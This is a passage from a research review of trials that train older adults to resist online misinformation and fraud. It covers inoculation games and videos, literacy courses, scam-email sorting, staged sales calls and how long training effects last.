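The oldest of the three age groups in this analysis ran from 48 to 88, so it included middle-aged people, according to *Educated but easily fooled*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the work. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* notes that older people who sign up for online studies may differ from the general population, although comparisons with offline studies suggest that the difference is small. The pattern may also be partly specific to Americans. In a Chinese experiment that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, people over 50 who had received a reminder about accuracy rated both true and false information as more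 credible than younger people did.

Older Americans look much worse outside surveys. According to research cited in Lyons's book *Misinformation and the Aging American* (2026), they were much more likely than younger people to visit dubious news sites in 2016 and 2020, and they shared about seven times as many links to such sites on Facebook. Lyons argues that simple cognitive decline does not explain this. Older Americans have relatively high news literacy, but that does not reliably predict what they share. Strong party loyalty and interest in politics lead them to trust and share stories that suit their side, and small, like-minded social circles reward them for it. The supply of dubious content also matters, because most of it online leans to the right and draws in older conservatives especially, whereas experiments tend to show a balanced set of headlines.

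If Lyons is right, training in spotting manipulation teaches many older adults a skill they already have and does nothing about their reasons for sharing. But much of this explanation is political, and party loyalty has little to do with whether a man moves his savings to a "safe account" when a caller tells him to. Older adults who judge messages well when a researcher asks them to may not stop to judge them when nobody asks, and that problem probably does carry over to fraud.

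### How little research compares age groups

Barnett and colleagues looked for studies published between February 2004 and the end of 2024 on psychological methods for helping people over 50 detect online misinformation. They found 16. Five taught general skills, two used reminders or warnings, and nine tested prebunking or debunking. Only four of those nine were about prebunking. Three used *Bad News*, one of them with just five participants over 50, and the fourth used a quiz about spotting fake Twitter accounts.

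The review excluded another 40 reports because they did not analyze results by age. Some of those studies may well have included many older people.

Ten of the 16 studies allowed a comparison between age groups. Older adults did better in four of them, and in the other six they either scored lower or improved less. This tally is hard to use because it mixes how well each group performs with how much it gains from the training. For example, if an older group went from 85 to 88 per cent correct and a younger group from 60 to 75, the older group would have scored higher but improved less.

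Barnett and colleagues conclude that prebunking and debunking seem to work best for older adults. Their evidence is weak because they mostly checked whether each study found any benefit, and a benefit can be too small to matter. They also acknowledge as a limitation that a single reviewer did all the screening.

### Trials of inoculation in older adults

The claim that older people gain less from *Bad News* comes from a study of the Swedish, German, Greek and Polish versions of the game, *Prebunking interventions based on “inoculation” theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren, 2020). Players took a before-and-after survey like the one from 2019. The Swedish version was a small pilot, with an effect size (d) of 0.24 for the false posts. In the other three countries, 4,888 players rated six false posts, one for each technique in the game. Their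 average rating fell from 2.50 before the game to 2.09 after it on the seven-point scale (d = 0.37).

Older players still improved on this measure, but slightly less than younger players. Each step up in age went with an improvement about 0.08 points smaller (coefficient −0.082), compared with an average improvement of 0.41 points.

We can learn little about pensioners from these numbers. Between 9 and 18 per cent of players were over 50, depending on the country. When Roozenbeek and colleagues charted the results by age, they counted everyone aged 30 or over as older. The players had chosen to play an online game, so the older ones were probably more at ease with computers than most people their age. The study also had no comparison group.

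Only the Swedish pilot included true posts, and it was too small to analyse by age. The smaller fall among older players might therefore mean that they learned less about manipulation, or equally that the game did less to make them suspicious of all posts, including true ones, which would be a good thing.

A much larger trial avoids several of these weaknesses. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) recruited 19,735 people aged 45 and over, with an average age of 57. They randomly assigned people to watch either a lesson or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Some of the researchers worked for the organisations that made the lesson videos. Each lesson covered one technique: scapegoating, taking information out of context or discrediting opponents. The lessons lasted 50 seconds, and participants in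 France, Germany and Italy could also receive a 20-second version.

| What participants did | 50-second lessons (d) | 20-second lessons (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated manipulative posts as more manipulative than neutral ones | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Identified the technique, or its absence | 0.20 to 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Preferred to share neutral posts | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

The longer videos' effect on identifying techniques averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.50 in the American experiments of 2022. The effects on sharing were much closer, at 0.14 and 0.17. The older sample might explain part of the difference, but the videos, languages and test questions also differed. Biddlestone and colleagues point instead to large differences between countries.

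People who had watched a lesson were also more likely to wrongly see a technique in a neutral post (d was between 0.13 and 0.20 for the longer videos). But they did not rate neutral posts as more manipulative, so some of these errors may reflect confusion about the names of techniques.

Age mostly made no difference within this sample. The two reported exceptions both involve the video about discrediting opponents. The short version improved judgements of manipulation only among the younger participants, and the long version raised confidence only among participants of average age or older. Both results were barely significant, and the researchers ran so many comparisons of this kind that either could be chance. Education made a difference more often, and some lessons helped only the more educated participants. Nobody in the trial was under 45, so it cannot show whether people of 60 gain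 less than people of 20.

In March 2021, Vivion, Dubé and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,500 Canadians aged 50 and over. They showed people disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. They compared people who received only the disinformation with people who received an inoculation message, and concluded that the message may protect the intention to get vaccinated. This method is closer to McGuire's original one than to inoculation games, because the message defended an existing intention for anyone who already meant to get the vaccine. The result suggests that claim-based inoculation can still work after 50.

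Udry's (2024) Georgia State University dissertation, *The Effect of Inoculation Interventions on Older Adults’ Belief in Repeated News*, compared younger and older adults in a study of inoculation and repetition. Participants received either a lesson on one misinformation technique or no lesson, then looked at neutral and manipulative social media posts. They rated the truth of repeated and new headlines immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. Repetition made headlines seem truer, and this effect was larger for older adults. The lesson reduced neither belief in misinformation nor the effect of repetition.

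The lesson seems not to have set off the process that inoculation depends on, so this result does not show that inoculation fails in old age. Udry measured threat and counterarguing (thinking of objections to what one is reading) and found that the lesson was related to neither. People who thought of objections were better at telling true headlines from false ones, so a lesson that got older people to argue back might have protected them. The experiment also did not test Lyons's 2023 suggestion to teach older people about the effect of repetition itself.

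### Courses in digital literacy

The largest improvement in older adults comes from a course that takes more effort than watching a short video. Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, tested an hour of interactive online lessons during the 2020 American election. The participants' average age was 67. Among the 143 people who took the course, the chance of correctly telling fake news from true rose from 64 to 85 per cent. Among the 238 who did not, it rose only from 55 to 57 per cent.

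The course taught lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Afterwards, participants were more likely to look something up before judging a headline. The gain was much larger than those from games and videos, possibly because the course taught people what to do, while games and videos mostly train them to notice things in the message itself.

However, the course may not have caused all of the gain. Barnett and colleagues class the study as non-randomised, and the two groups started nine points apart. The people who took the course may already have been more motivated or skilled, and so more ready to learn.

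A similar course in Spain had weaker results. According to Barnett and colleagues, Sádaba and colleagues (2023) drew on the American course to teach media literacy to 87 people over 50. Those who attended at least five sessions got better at recognising true headlines but improved less at spotting false ones. Their political views also swayed their judgements less than before. But participants became more confident without necessarily becoming more accurate, and many dropped out.

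This outcome is reasonable for reading the news, where older people tend to err by doubting what is true. It is the opposite of what is needed against fraud, where the costly mistake is to believe a false message. Overconfidence could also do direct harm, because a person who feels sure of recognising a fake caller has less reason to hang up and ring the bank. Training does not always raise confidence, and in the European trial the lesson on missing context slightly lowered it.

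### Why older adults might gain less

When older people gain less from inoculation training, the lesson's design may be the reason. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that they designed *Bad News* for players aged 15 to 35, so older players may have been less absorbed in it. They add that it may work less well for people unfamiliar with the internet. If design is the problem, the gap should shrink when a lesson suits its audience. The European videos fit this prediction. They required no gaming skill and mostly worked equally well regardless of viewers' age or digital literacy.

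Older people have welcomed lessons designed with them in mind, but there is little evidence so far that the lessons work. Barnett and colleagues report that people over 65 in Slovenia were enthusiastic about a fact-checking game they had helped to design, but the study was qualitative. In an American experiment, people aged 50 to 65 who read a comic strip about misinformation detected misinformation better than younger people who read the same strip, but the strip did not work significantly better than plain text or no lesson.

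Older adults may also gain less because they start out better at spotting false information. Craig and Vijaykumar found that British participants over 55 were already so good at detecting false health claims that corrections had little room to improve their scores. In another study in the Lancaster review, stronger warnings helped younger adults notice errors but did little for people over 65, who already noticed them without help. The same limit could apply to *Bad News*. A player who rates a false post at 2 out of 7 before the game can lower that rating by only one point. A smaller gain of this kind is not a concern, because the older group ends up at least as well protected. Harder test items would show whether older players gained less for this reason.

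Cognitive decline is the more worrying possibility. *Older adults and online health misinformation* (Hu, Jin and Zhang, 2026), a review of 26 studies, lists it among the causes of susceptibility, along with gaps in digital and health literacy, emotional influences and social relationships. If decline limits learning, older people should gain less from training even when they start at the same level as younger people, and the gap should widen with age and with time since the training. One Australian study of corrections found a similar pattern, with people aged 50 to 64 retaining their corrected beliefs better than people over 65, particularly after three weeks. But age is only a rough proxy for memory or reasoning. Trials of misinformation training rarely measure these abilities directly, although one trial of investment-fraud training did examine results by cognitive ability.

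The right response depends on the explanation. A badly designed lesson needs redesigning, while people who already score highly may not need the lesson. If memory is the limit, a better video will not help much, and repeated practice or a rule written on a card beside the phone is more likely to work. The four-country study does not show which response is right, as Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge. For players between 30 and 60, though, the gap is so small that design and starting scores could explain it without any decline. Decline becomes a more plausible explanation from the late sixties onwards, but the trials have the fewest participants in that age range.

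### People over 75 and people with cognitive impairment

Almost nothing in this research applies directly to the oldest adults. Barnett and colleagues name people over 70 as a gap in the evidence, and none of their 16 studies set the threshold for "older" above 65. In the European trial, a person of 75 would have been about two standard deviations above the average age. A lesson might help people of 66 and do nothing for people of 85, and an average for everyone over 65 can hide that difference. Barnett and colleagues recommend treating age as a continuous number so that researchers can see where effects begin to change.

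Recruitment methods also leave out the people researchers know least about. Barnett and colleagues cite figures from the charity Age UK showing that about 2.4 million people over 65 in the United Kingdom use the internet less than once a month. Online recruitment misses most of them. The European trial then removed 7,792 people who failed attention checks. Such checks would remove someone who could no longer follow the instructions, though many of those removed were probably careless or bored.

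Barnett and colleagues describe no trial in people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. Such a trial would face difficulties that existing ones avoid, because participants might forget the lesson within a day, or remember the example but forget that it was a warning. An 82-year-old with a landline, no computer and a failing memory could not have taken part in most studies of what works for older adults.

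## Trials of training against fraud and sales pitches

The trials so far asked people what they thought of headlines and posts. A fraud trial has to measure whether people would hand over money or personal details. This is hard to test without deceiving them or putting their savings at risk, which may be one reason such trials are rare. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025), in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud*, note that there is very little research on what protects older adults from fraud. The existing trials use very different tests, from sorting emails on a screen to taking a call from a pushy salesman.

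### Spotting fake messages from a pensions agency

Some of the trials closest to McGuire's method deal with criminals who impersonate the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays state pensions in the United States. Robb and Wendel, in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, randomly assigned American adults to four groups. One group practised on six messages (five emails and a letter), half of them fake. They guessed whether each message was real, learned the answer, and then saw tips laid over the message showing what they should have checked. In the emails, they could hover over a link to see where it led or open the header to see where the email came from. The practice took a median of 4.6 minutes.

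Another group read the same advice as written tips, without the practice. A third read a warning that the agency already emails to the public, and the last read about internet addiction. One to 13 days later, participants judged 12 new messages, seven fake and five genuine. Of the 1,065 people in the sample, 712 finished both rounds and passed the attention checks.

| What participants received | Correct answers (of 12) | Fakes accepted (of 7) | Genuine messages rejected (of 5) |
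|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reading | 8.11 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| Written tips | 8.10 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| The agency's own warning | 7.92 | 2.41 | 1.68 |
| Interactive practice | 8.93 | 1.81 | 1.26 |

Only the practice made a detectable difference. People who had practised accepted 26 per cent of the fakes, compared with 32 per cent among those who had read about internet addiction. They also rejected fewer of the genuine messages, 25 per cent compared with 33 per cent, so greater suspicion alone cannot explain the result. On the simple measure of discernment, the practice group scored 49 points and the comparison group 35.

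People seem to have learned at least as much about recognising genuine messages as about spotting fake ones. They clearly improved on four of the 12 messages, three of which were genuine. For example, 85 per cent of the practice group recognised that an email about replacing a Social Security card was genuine, compared with 64 per cent of the comparison group. The fake one was an urgent appeal in the name of the Red Cross, which 63 per cent of the practice group spotted, compared with 42 per cent of the comparison group.

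The Red Cross result shows transfer, because the practice messages were all real or fake messages from the Social Security Administration. Participants improved by 0.37 messages on those involving other organisations, including Amazon, and by 0.45 on those involving the agency.

The lesson did not transfer to text messages. On average, the practice group judged 1.43 of the two text messages correctly and the comparison group 1.46. The small gain for letters could be due to chance. Robb and Wendel do not find this surprising, because readers cannot hover over a link on paper or in most text-message apps. A false web address can reveal a fake Amazon as readily as a fake pensions agency, but only where the reader can see the address. The result fits the prediction that lessons about cues transfer badly to a new channel.

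Written tips did help in one side test, in which the inbox showed every sender's full address, so fake government addresses stood out beside the real ones. People who had only read the tips did about as well as people who had practised. The sample was small (190 people finished) and unrepresentative. Still, written advice may be enough when the clue is already visible, but people may need practice before they will look for a hidden one.

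The gain was smaller among people who took the test later. When Robb and Wendel tested people a median of 3.5 days after the practice, the practice group got 1.1 more messages right than the comparison group. At a median of 11.5 days, it got 0.56 more right. Participants partly chose when to reply, so those tested earlier and later may have differed in other ways.

A second trial tested people in a working email program that showed senders' names but hid their addresses, as most do. About two weeks after the lesson, the practice group still did better, averaging 8.09 correct answers compared with 7.38. It also opened about twice as many email headers, so people were using what they had learned and not just guessing better. After four weeks the practice group still scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only 434 people completed that test, which made a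 small effect hard to detect.

### What the gain means among 1,000 messages

Scams make up a much smaller share of real mail than they did of the test messages. Suppose someone receives 1,000 messages, 10 of them scams, and makes mistakes at the rates in Robb and Wendel's first trial. Without practice, this person accepts 32.0 per cent of the scams (3.2 on average) and rejects 33.0 per cent of the genuine messages (about 327). With practice, the person accepts 25.9 per cent of the scams (2.6 on average) and rejects 25.2 per cent of the genuine messages (about 249).

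| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scams believed (of 10) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Scams flagged (of 10) | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Genuine messages wrongly flagged (of 990) | 327 | 249 |
| Messages flagged for each scam caught | 49 | 35 |

After the practice, people catch about half a scam more on average and flag almost 80 fewer genuine messages. But they still miss two or three scams, and 34 of every 35 messages they flag are genuine. Someone who called the supposed sender of every flagged message would make more than 250 calls.

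These figures probably exaggerate the false alarms. Robb and Wendel chose messages of varied difficulty and say that the mix does not represent a real inbox. In one genuine letter, the agency wrote that it was "contacting a few people", and more than half of the comparison group thought the letter was fake. A message from a daughter about Sunday lunch would not raise such doubts. But even if a person wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of genuine messages, there would be about 50 false alarms for every 10 scams.

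A missed scam can also cost thousands of times more than a false alarm, so the two errors should not count equally. Even with judgement improved by this much, a person would still be exposed, because falling for two or three of every 10 scams is enough to empty a savings account.

### A similar lesson for people around 70

Robb and Wendel did not report whether the practice worked as well for older participants as for younger ones. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, adapted their design to compare 108 adults aged 54 to 81 (average age 70) with 106 younger adults from a university. Everyone judged 24 emails before the lesson and 24 new ones straight after it. Half of each set were scams.

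One group read a list of five warning signs: a wrong sender's address, spelling mistakes, urgency, pressure to click on a link and a request for sensitive information. The interactive group read the same list, typed the signs out, and then had to find two of them in each of three scam emails. A third group had no lesson. These are the results for the older adults:

| Lesson | Scams flagged, before | Scams flagged, after | Genuine emails flagged, before | Genuine emails flagged, after |
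|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 68% | 38% | 40% |
| Reading only | 73% | 80% | 41% | 50% |
| Interactive | 70% | 77% | 44% | 55% |

After either lesson, older adults flagged more scams but also more genuine emails, though these changes were too small to rule out chance. In a signal detection analysis that covered both age groups, neither lesson improved people's ability to tell scams from genuine emails. Both lessons made people more likely to call any email a scam, by about as much at age 70 as at age 20.

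Two such similar lessons had surprisingly different results, perhaps because of the practice material. Robb and Wendel's participants practised on equal numbers of genuine and fake messages and learned the answer each time, whereas Alberts and colleagues gave people only scams. Some of the warning signs are also unreliable, since many genuine emails ask people to click on a link. Forgetting cannot be the reason, because the test came immediately after the lesson. But only about 36 older adults received each lesson, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

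After the interactive lesson, older adults mistook more than half of the genuine emails for scams. Alberts and colleagues see some value in the extra caution, which may make people less vulnerable to fraud. That would be more convincing if older adults had been less cautious to begin with, because few people could manage their affairs while distrusting that much of their genuine mail. Across both age groups, people in the interactive group also became more confident in their answers but no better at telling scams from genuine emails.

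### Arguing with a simulated fraudster

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, built a training programme called ROLESafe in which the fraudster, unlike an email, replies when the trainee hesitates. They tested it at a community centre in China with 144 people aged 50 and over. More than half were in their fifties, and only five were 80 or older.

All participants first read about tactics that fraudsters use to sell investments and health products, such as promising high returns at low risk or exaggerating an illness to frighten the buyer. The control group received no further training. "Experiencers" then chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which played a fraudster. "Helpers" tried to talk a potential victim, also played by GPT-4o, out of falling for a fraud. "Observers" read a finished conversation between a fraudster and a target.

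In the test, participants read an account of a fraud and picked out its tactics from a list of six. Deng and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which is twice the number of tactics a person correctly picked, divided by the number they picked plus the number present. Someone who picks four tactics, including all three that are present, scores 6/7, or 0.86. The Helpers and the Experiencers both scored higher than the control group, and the Helpers also scored higher than the Observers. The Observers did not reliably outscore people who had only read the material.

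Helpers may have had the advantage partly because they kept talking. The model used all three of its assigned tactics in 90 per cent of Helpers' conversations, compared with 35 per cent of Experiencers'. Most of the Experiencers' shorter chats ended because the person showed no interest in the offer or left. Either response would protect someone's money from a real fraudster, but in this trial it meant seeing fewer tactics before a test on tactics. The control group also spent less time on the subject, so some of the benefit could come from extra exposure rather than from playing a role.

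About a month later, 84 people were tested again, and the groups no longer differed reliably. Their scores had not clearly fallen, though. The control group had improved slightly, and three of the four groups had fewer than 20 people left. It is therefore unclear whether the benefit had faded or the groups had become too small to detect it.

Deng and colleagues left honest conversations out of the test because they wanted to know whether people could identify particular tactics. Participants knew that every case was a fraud, so they never had to decide whether to trust anyone, as a real target must with a friendly stranger.

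### Judging investment offers

Because honest sellers use many of the same methods as fraudsters, a lesson about selling has to teach people when a method is misleading. *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) tested this approach with advertisements that relied on authority figures. Participants learned to tell a legitimate authority, such as a real expert speaking about their own field, from an illegitimate one. Afterwards, advertisements with illegitimate authorities persuaded them less, and those with legitimate authorities persuaded them more.

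The effect carried over to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session. Resistance was greatest when the researchers first showed participants that they could be deceived themselves, a particularly direct form of inoculation's threat component.

Burke and colleagues tested a broader lesson about selling on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, randomly assigned people to a three-minute video, a text with the same content or no lesson. The average age was 54. The lesson covered five tactics common in investment fraud:

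- "Phantom riches": promising enormous returns.
- "Source credibility": posing as a legitimate expert.
- "Social consensus": claiming that many similar people have already invested.
- "Scarcity": creating a false sense of urgency.
- "Reciprocity": offering a gift or discount so that the target feels obliged to give something back.

Participants then saw two fraudulent investment offers, adapted from real ones, and a genuine offer from a large brokerage firm. They rated how likely they would be to invest if they had the money, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got it again in the other format, as a booster. Everyone rated offers again at six months.

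| Lesson | Frauds, straight away | Genuine offer, straight away | Frauds, six months | Genuine offers, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Both, three months apart | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Without a lesson, people liked the frauds slightly better than the genuine offer. Immediately after a lesson, their willingness to invest in the frauds was 44 per cent (text) or 42 per cent (video) lower than without one, according to a summary by Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021). Their willingness to invest in the genuine offer was also lower, but only by 12 per cent (text) or 7 per cent (video).

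The researchers also asked participants to predict what would happen to their money by distributing 20 balls among five outcomes, from losing most or all of it to making a lot. For the fraudulent offers, people without a lesson put 29 per cent of the balls on some kind of loss, while those who had just read the text put 56 per cent. So the lower ratings reflect a belief that the offers were dangerous, not just a lack of interest in investing.

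At six months, people who had received only one lesson were no better at rejecting frauds than people who had received none. Those who had received the booster were about 10 per cent less willing to invest in frauds than the control group, with no reliable change in their willingness to invest in genuine offers. Of the booster group, 53 per cent correctly answered all five questions in a test on investment fraud, compared with 43 per cent of people without a lesson. Yet after two lessons, people still preferred the frauds (5.2) to the genuine offers (4.6).

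The second lesson may have helped because it was more recent, rather than because it repeated the material. People who received it had last seen the material three months before the final test, while everyone else in the lesson groups had last seen it six months before. A single lesson at the three-month point might have worked as well, but the trial had no group that received its only lesson then.

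The trial also offers evidence on whether limited cognitive ability makes this kind of training less effective, a question that research on misinformation leaves open. Participants had earlier taken tests of number skills, vocabulary and verbal analogies. Among the third with the lowest scores, the two lessons together had no detectable effect at six months. Among everyone else, willingness to invest in frauds was 13 per cent lower than in the control group. Results by financial literacy were similar, with a drop of 14 per cent among the more literate and no detectable effect among the least literate third.

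The text alone may have harmed low scorers. At six months, those who had received only the text put their chance of losing money on the frauds about six percentage points lower than low scorers who had received no lesson. There was no such pattern with the video. This result from one subgroup could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a leaflet on people who read with difficulty before posting it to every pensioner.

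Burke and Perez-Arce (2019) planned to compare age groups in their preregistration of the trial, *Educational Interventions to Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*. The 2021 paper instead reports differences by cognitive ability and financial literacy.

The choice of offers probably made the test easier than spotting fraud in real life. The fraudulent offers used several of the five tactics, while the genuine offer was copied word for word from a large brokerage firm and may have contained few of them. If so, participants could have done well by counting tactics. This approach would not help against a fraudster who offers a modest return, sets no deadline and imitates a bank's writing style.

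### Staged sales calls

Because saying no to a person is harder than choosing a low number on a screen, several American teams have had someone phone trained people with a fraudulent offer. Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola, who work for the foundation that funded Burke and colleagues' trial, describe one such test in a chapter of *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus, 2017).

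The foundation and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, had developed a 90-minute workshop called *Outsmarting Investment Fraud*. It aimed to convince people that they were vulnerable, show them fraudsters' tactics and teach them to check a seller and a product before investing. Three days after the workshop, a telemarketer with experience of high-pressure selling rang participants and offered to send information about an oil and gas investment, a field in which fraud is common. Of those who had attended, 18 per cent agreed to give their contact details, compared with 36 per cent of people who had signed up for the following week's workshop.

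People from the next workshop were a sensible comparison group because both groups had been interested enough to register. However, the comparison was not fully random, and some people who register never turn up. The test also came only three days after the lesson, and it measured whether people handed over contact details rather than money.

No one called participants with an honest offer, so the workshop may have taught them to refuse all callers rather than to recognise dishonest ones. That hardly matters for this kind of call, because an investor who turns down every stranger selling oil wells by telephone loses almost nothing. Training that only makes people suspicious can therefore be good if it limits their suspicion to approaches they can safely refuse.

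A telephone warning can also help people resist fraud. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes an AARP trial from 2003 with people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists that the FBI had seized. Volunteers reached 119 of them and either warned them about telemarketing fraud or asked them about television programmes. Within five days, each person received a second call with a fraudulent sales pitch. Those who had been warned were significantly less likely to fall for it.

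Scheibe and colleagues (2014) then asked whether a warning has to match the fraud. Jensen and colleagues report that the participants were 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers at an AARP call centre warned some about the scam they would later face, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about television. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, the researchers selected these people without their consent. This raises an ethical problem but makes the test more realistic, because people who agree to join a fraud study may be on their guard.

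Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned participants and told them that they qualified for a government grant. A company would charge $279 to help them apply. The caller asked them to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number. The researchers classed each answer as clear acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal or clear refusal.

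The Stanford Center on Longevity's summary, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, reports that people who had received either warning were less likely to clearly accept a scam offer than people who had received none. A warning about the same scam led to more clear refusals, while a warning about a different scam led to more sceptical acceptances. The same-scam warning worked only at two weeks, but the different-scam warning still worked at four.

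The distinction resembles the one between claim-based and technique-based inoculation. When a caller offers a bogus government grant, someone who has heard about that fraud can recognise it and hang up, but someone who has only heard about a bogus lottery has to notice what the two frauds have in common, and may have doubts but no firm reason to refuse. A person who accepts despite doubts is poorly protected, because the invoice still arrives and the fraudster now knows that the person will listen. But the doubts may lead the person to show the invoice to a friend before paying.

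It is harder to explain why the less specific warning should last longer. Perhaps people soon forget the details of one scam but keep a general sense that callers can be dishonest. The difference may also be due to chance, because dividing 895 people among three kinds of call and two delays leaves only about 150 in each combination, if the groups were equal in size. A sensible warning would describe a current scam that people can recognise and explain what it shares with other scams.

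The participants had already lost money to fraud, which could affect the result in either direction. They may have been unusually easy to persuade, or unusually willing to listen to a warning. Burke and colleagues raise the second possibility and add that phone calls take much more time and money than a video.

### Which tests come closest to a real fraud

The most realistic outcome to measure is whether people later send money to real criminals. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) measured a close proxy for this in a randomised trial with older people who had already paid mail fraudsters. One group received a letter from the Postal Inspection Service that told them they had paid money in response to a scam, warned that others might target them and explained how to spot mail fraud. Another group received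 the same letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart, while the control group received nothing.

Over the next four months, postal inspectors collected the return addresses on fraud victims' mail that the inspectors had detained, and the researchers matched these with the addresses in the trial. Repeat victimisation was 8.6 per cent lower after the single letter and 22.4 per cent lower after the full series than in the control group. The published abstract does not give the number of participants or the rate in the control group, so the number of people the letters protected is unknown. The measure would also miss anyone who switched to paying by phone or online.

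This letter helped, whereas written tips and an official warning had no effect in Robb and Wendel's first trial. One difference is that the letter told readers about their own loss, so they could hardly think of fraud as something that happened to others. Sagarin and colleagues' results also suggest that this difference matters. However, the outcomes and participants differed too, and no trial has compared a personal letter with an impersonal one.

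Here are the outcomes of the fraud trials, from the least to the most realistic:

| What participants did | Trials | Longest follow-up | Honest messages or offers in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the tactics in a case they knew to be fraud | Deng and colleagues | One month | No |
| Sorted messages into genuine and fake | Robb and Wendel; Alberts and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes |
| Rated how likely they would be to invest | Burke and colleagues | Six months | Yes |
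| Answered a staged sales call | The investor workshop; AARP; Scheibe and colleagues | Four weeks | No |
| Replied to real fraudsters by post | DeLiema and colleagues | Four months | No |

The table starts with the least realistic outcomes, so ratings of advertisements, as in Sagarin and colleagues' experiments, belong near the top. Burke and colleagues' ratings are more realistic than sorting because participants said what they would do, although nobody had to hand over money. The order is a matter of judgement, and a realistic outcome does not make up for a weak comparison group. For example, the workshop's staged call is more lifelike than Robb and Wendel's emails, but Robb and Wendel assigned people to groups at random.

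Training reduced compliance in all the more realistic tests. But most of these tests involved people who had already lost money or had signed up for a workshop, and in each the fraudster was a stranger making an offer. None included an honest call or letter for comparison. The tests with genuine messages took place on a screen, where participants had nothing to lose. A trial could combine the two approaches by staging a fraudulent call and a genuine one, such as a clinic confirming an appointment, and counting how often people refused each.

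## How long the effects last

Months may pass between the training and a person's first encounter with a fraudster, and by then they may remember little of what they learned. Van der Linden and colleagues report that inoculation makes misinformation seem less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more when people receive brief reminders. Individual trials vary more widely. In one, the effect was gone after two weeks, and in another it had not faded after five months. Much of the difference seems to come from how researchers ran the follow-ups.

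### Texts, games and videos a month later

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans, who were tested straight after a lesson, about ten days later or about a month later. Some also received a booster around the tenth day. In the first three experiments, people who had a lesson took only one test afterwards, because answering questions about a lesson can refresh their memory of it.

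The text lesson was claim-based. It told people that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, and warned them about attempts to deny this. Participants later read a misleading petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree (the correct answer is 97%). Without the lesson, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. When people read the petition straight after the lesson, their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%. The lesson's effect (d) was 0.74 at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among people who reread the text on the eighth day, it was 0.48 at 29 days, though the difference from a single reading could be due to chance.

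*Bad News* had a similar effect at first, with a d of 0.78 for ratings of misleading posts. After nine days this had fallen to 0.24, which could be due to chance, and after 29 days there was no reliable effect. A five-minute booster version of the game did not change that, although people who played it remembered the original better. Because many participants dropped out, the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, so a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

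The text's effect may have lasted longer than the game's because a reader can pass the test by recalling one fact, whereas a player has to recognise six techniques in posts about new subjects. Spotting fraud is more like the player's task, since the story changes from one caller to the next.

The other three experiments used the video on emotional language. A 30-second version worked as well as the full one, which lasts nearly two minutes. When people took no test on the day they watched, the effect stopped being reliable within two weeks. In the last experiment, everyone judged posts immediately after the video and again 29 days later, and the effect was still present at the second test. Maertens and colleagues think the first test acted as a booster. If they are right, a short quiz at the end of a lesson is an easy way to make its effect last, but someone who sees the video as an advertisement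 will not get a quiz.

The last experiment also compared boosters. The first video had an effect of 0.30 just after participants watched it. Nine days after the lesson, they watched a second video.

| Second video | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones at 29 days (d) | Extra memory of the lesson (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | – |
| A warning with no explanation | 0.26 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
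| The same lesson again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| An explanation with no warning | 0.44 | 0.27 |

### Forgetting the lesson or losing the will to resist

An inoculation could wear off because people forget how the trick works, or because they stop feeling threatened and no longer bother to defend themselves. The second explanation follows from inoculation theory's traditional emphasis on threat. Maertens and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving participants a 12-question quiz on the lesson's content and asking them to rate their motivation to resist misinformation. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the lesson's effect came from memory and how much from motivation.

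Memory was the stronger predictor in all three formats. Maertens and colleagues propose a "memory-motivation" model, in which motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory determines how long its effect lasts. The effect also faded as memories do, fastest soon after the lesson. This conflicts with McGuire's suggestion that resistance needs a few days to develop.

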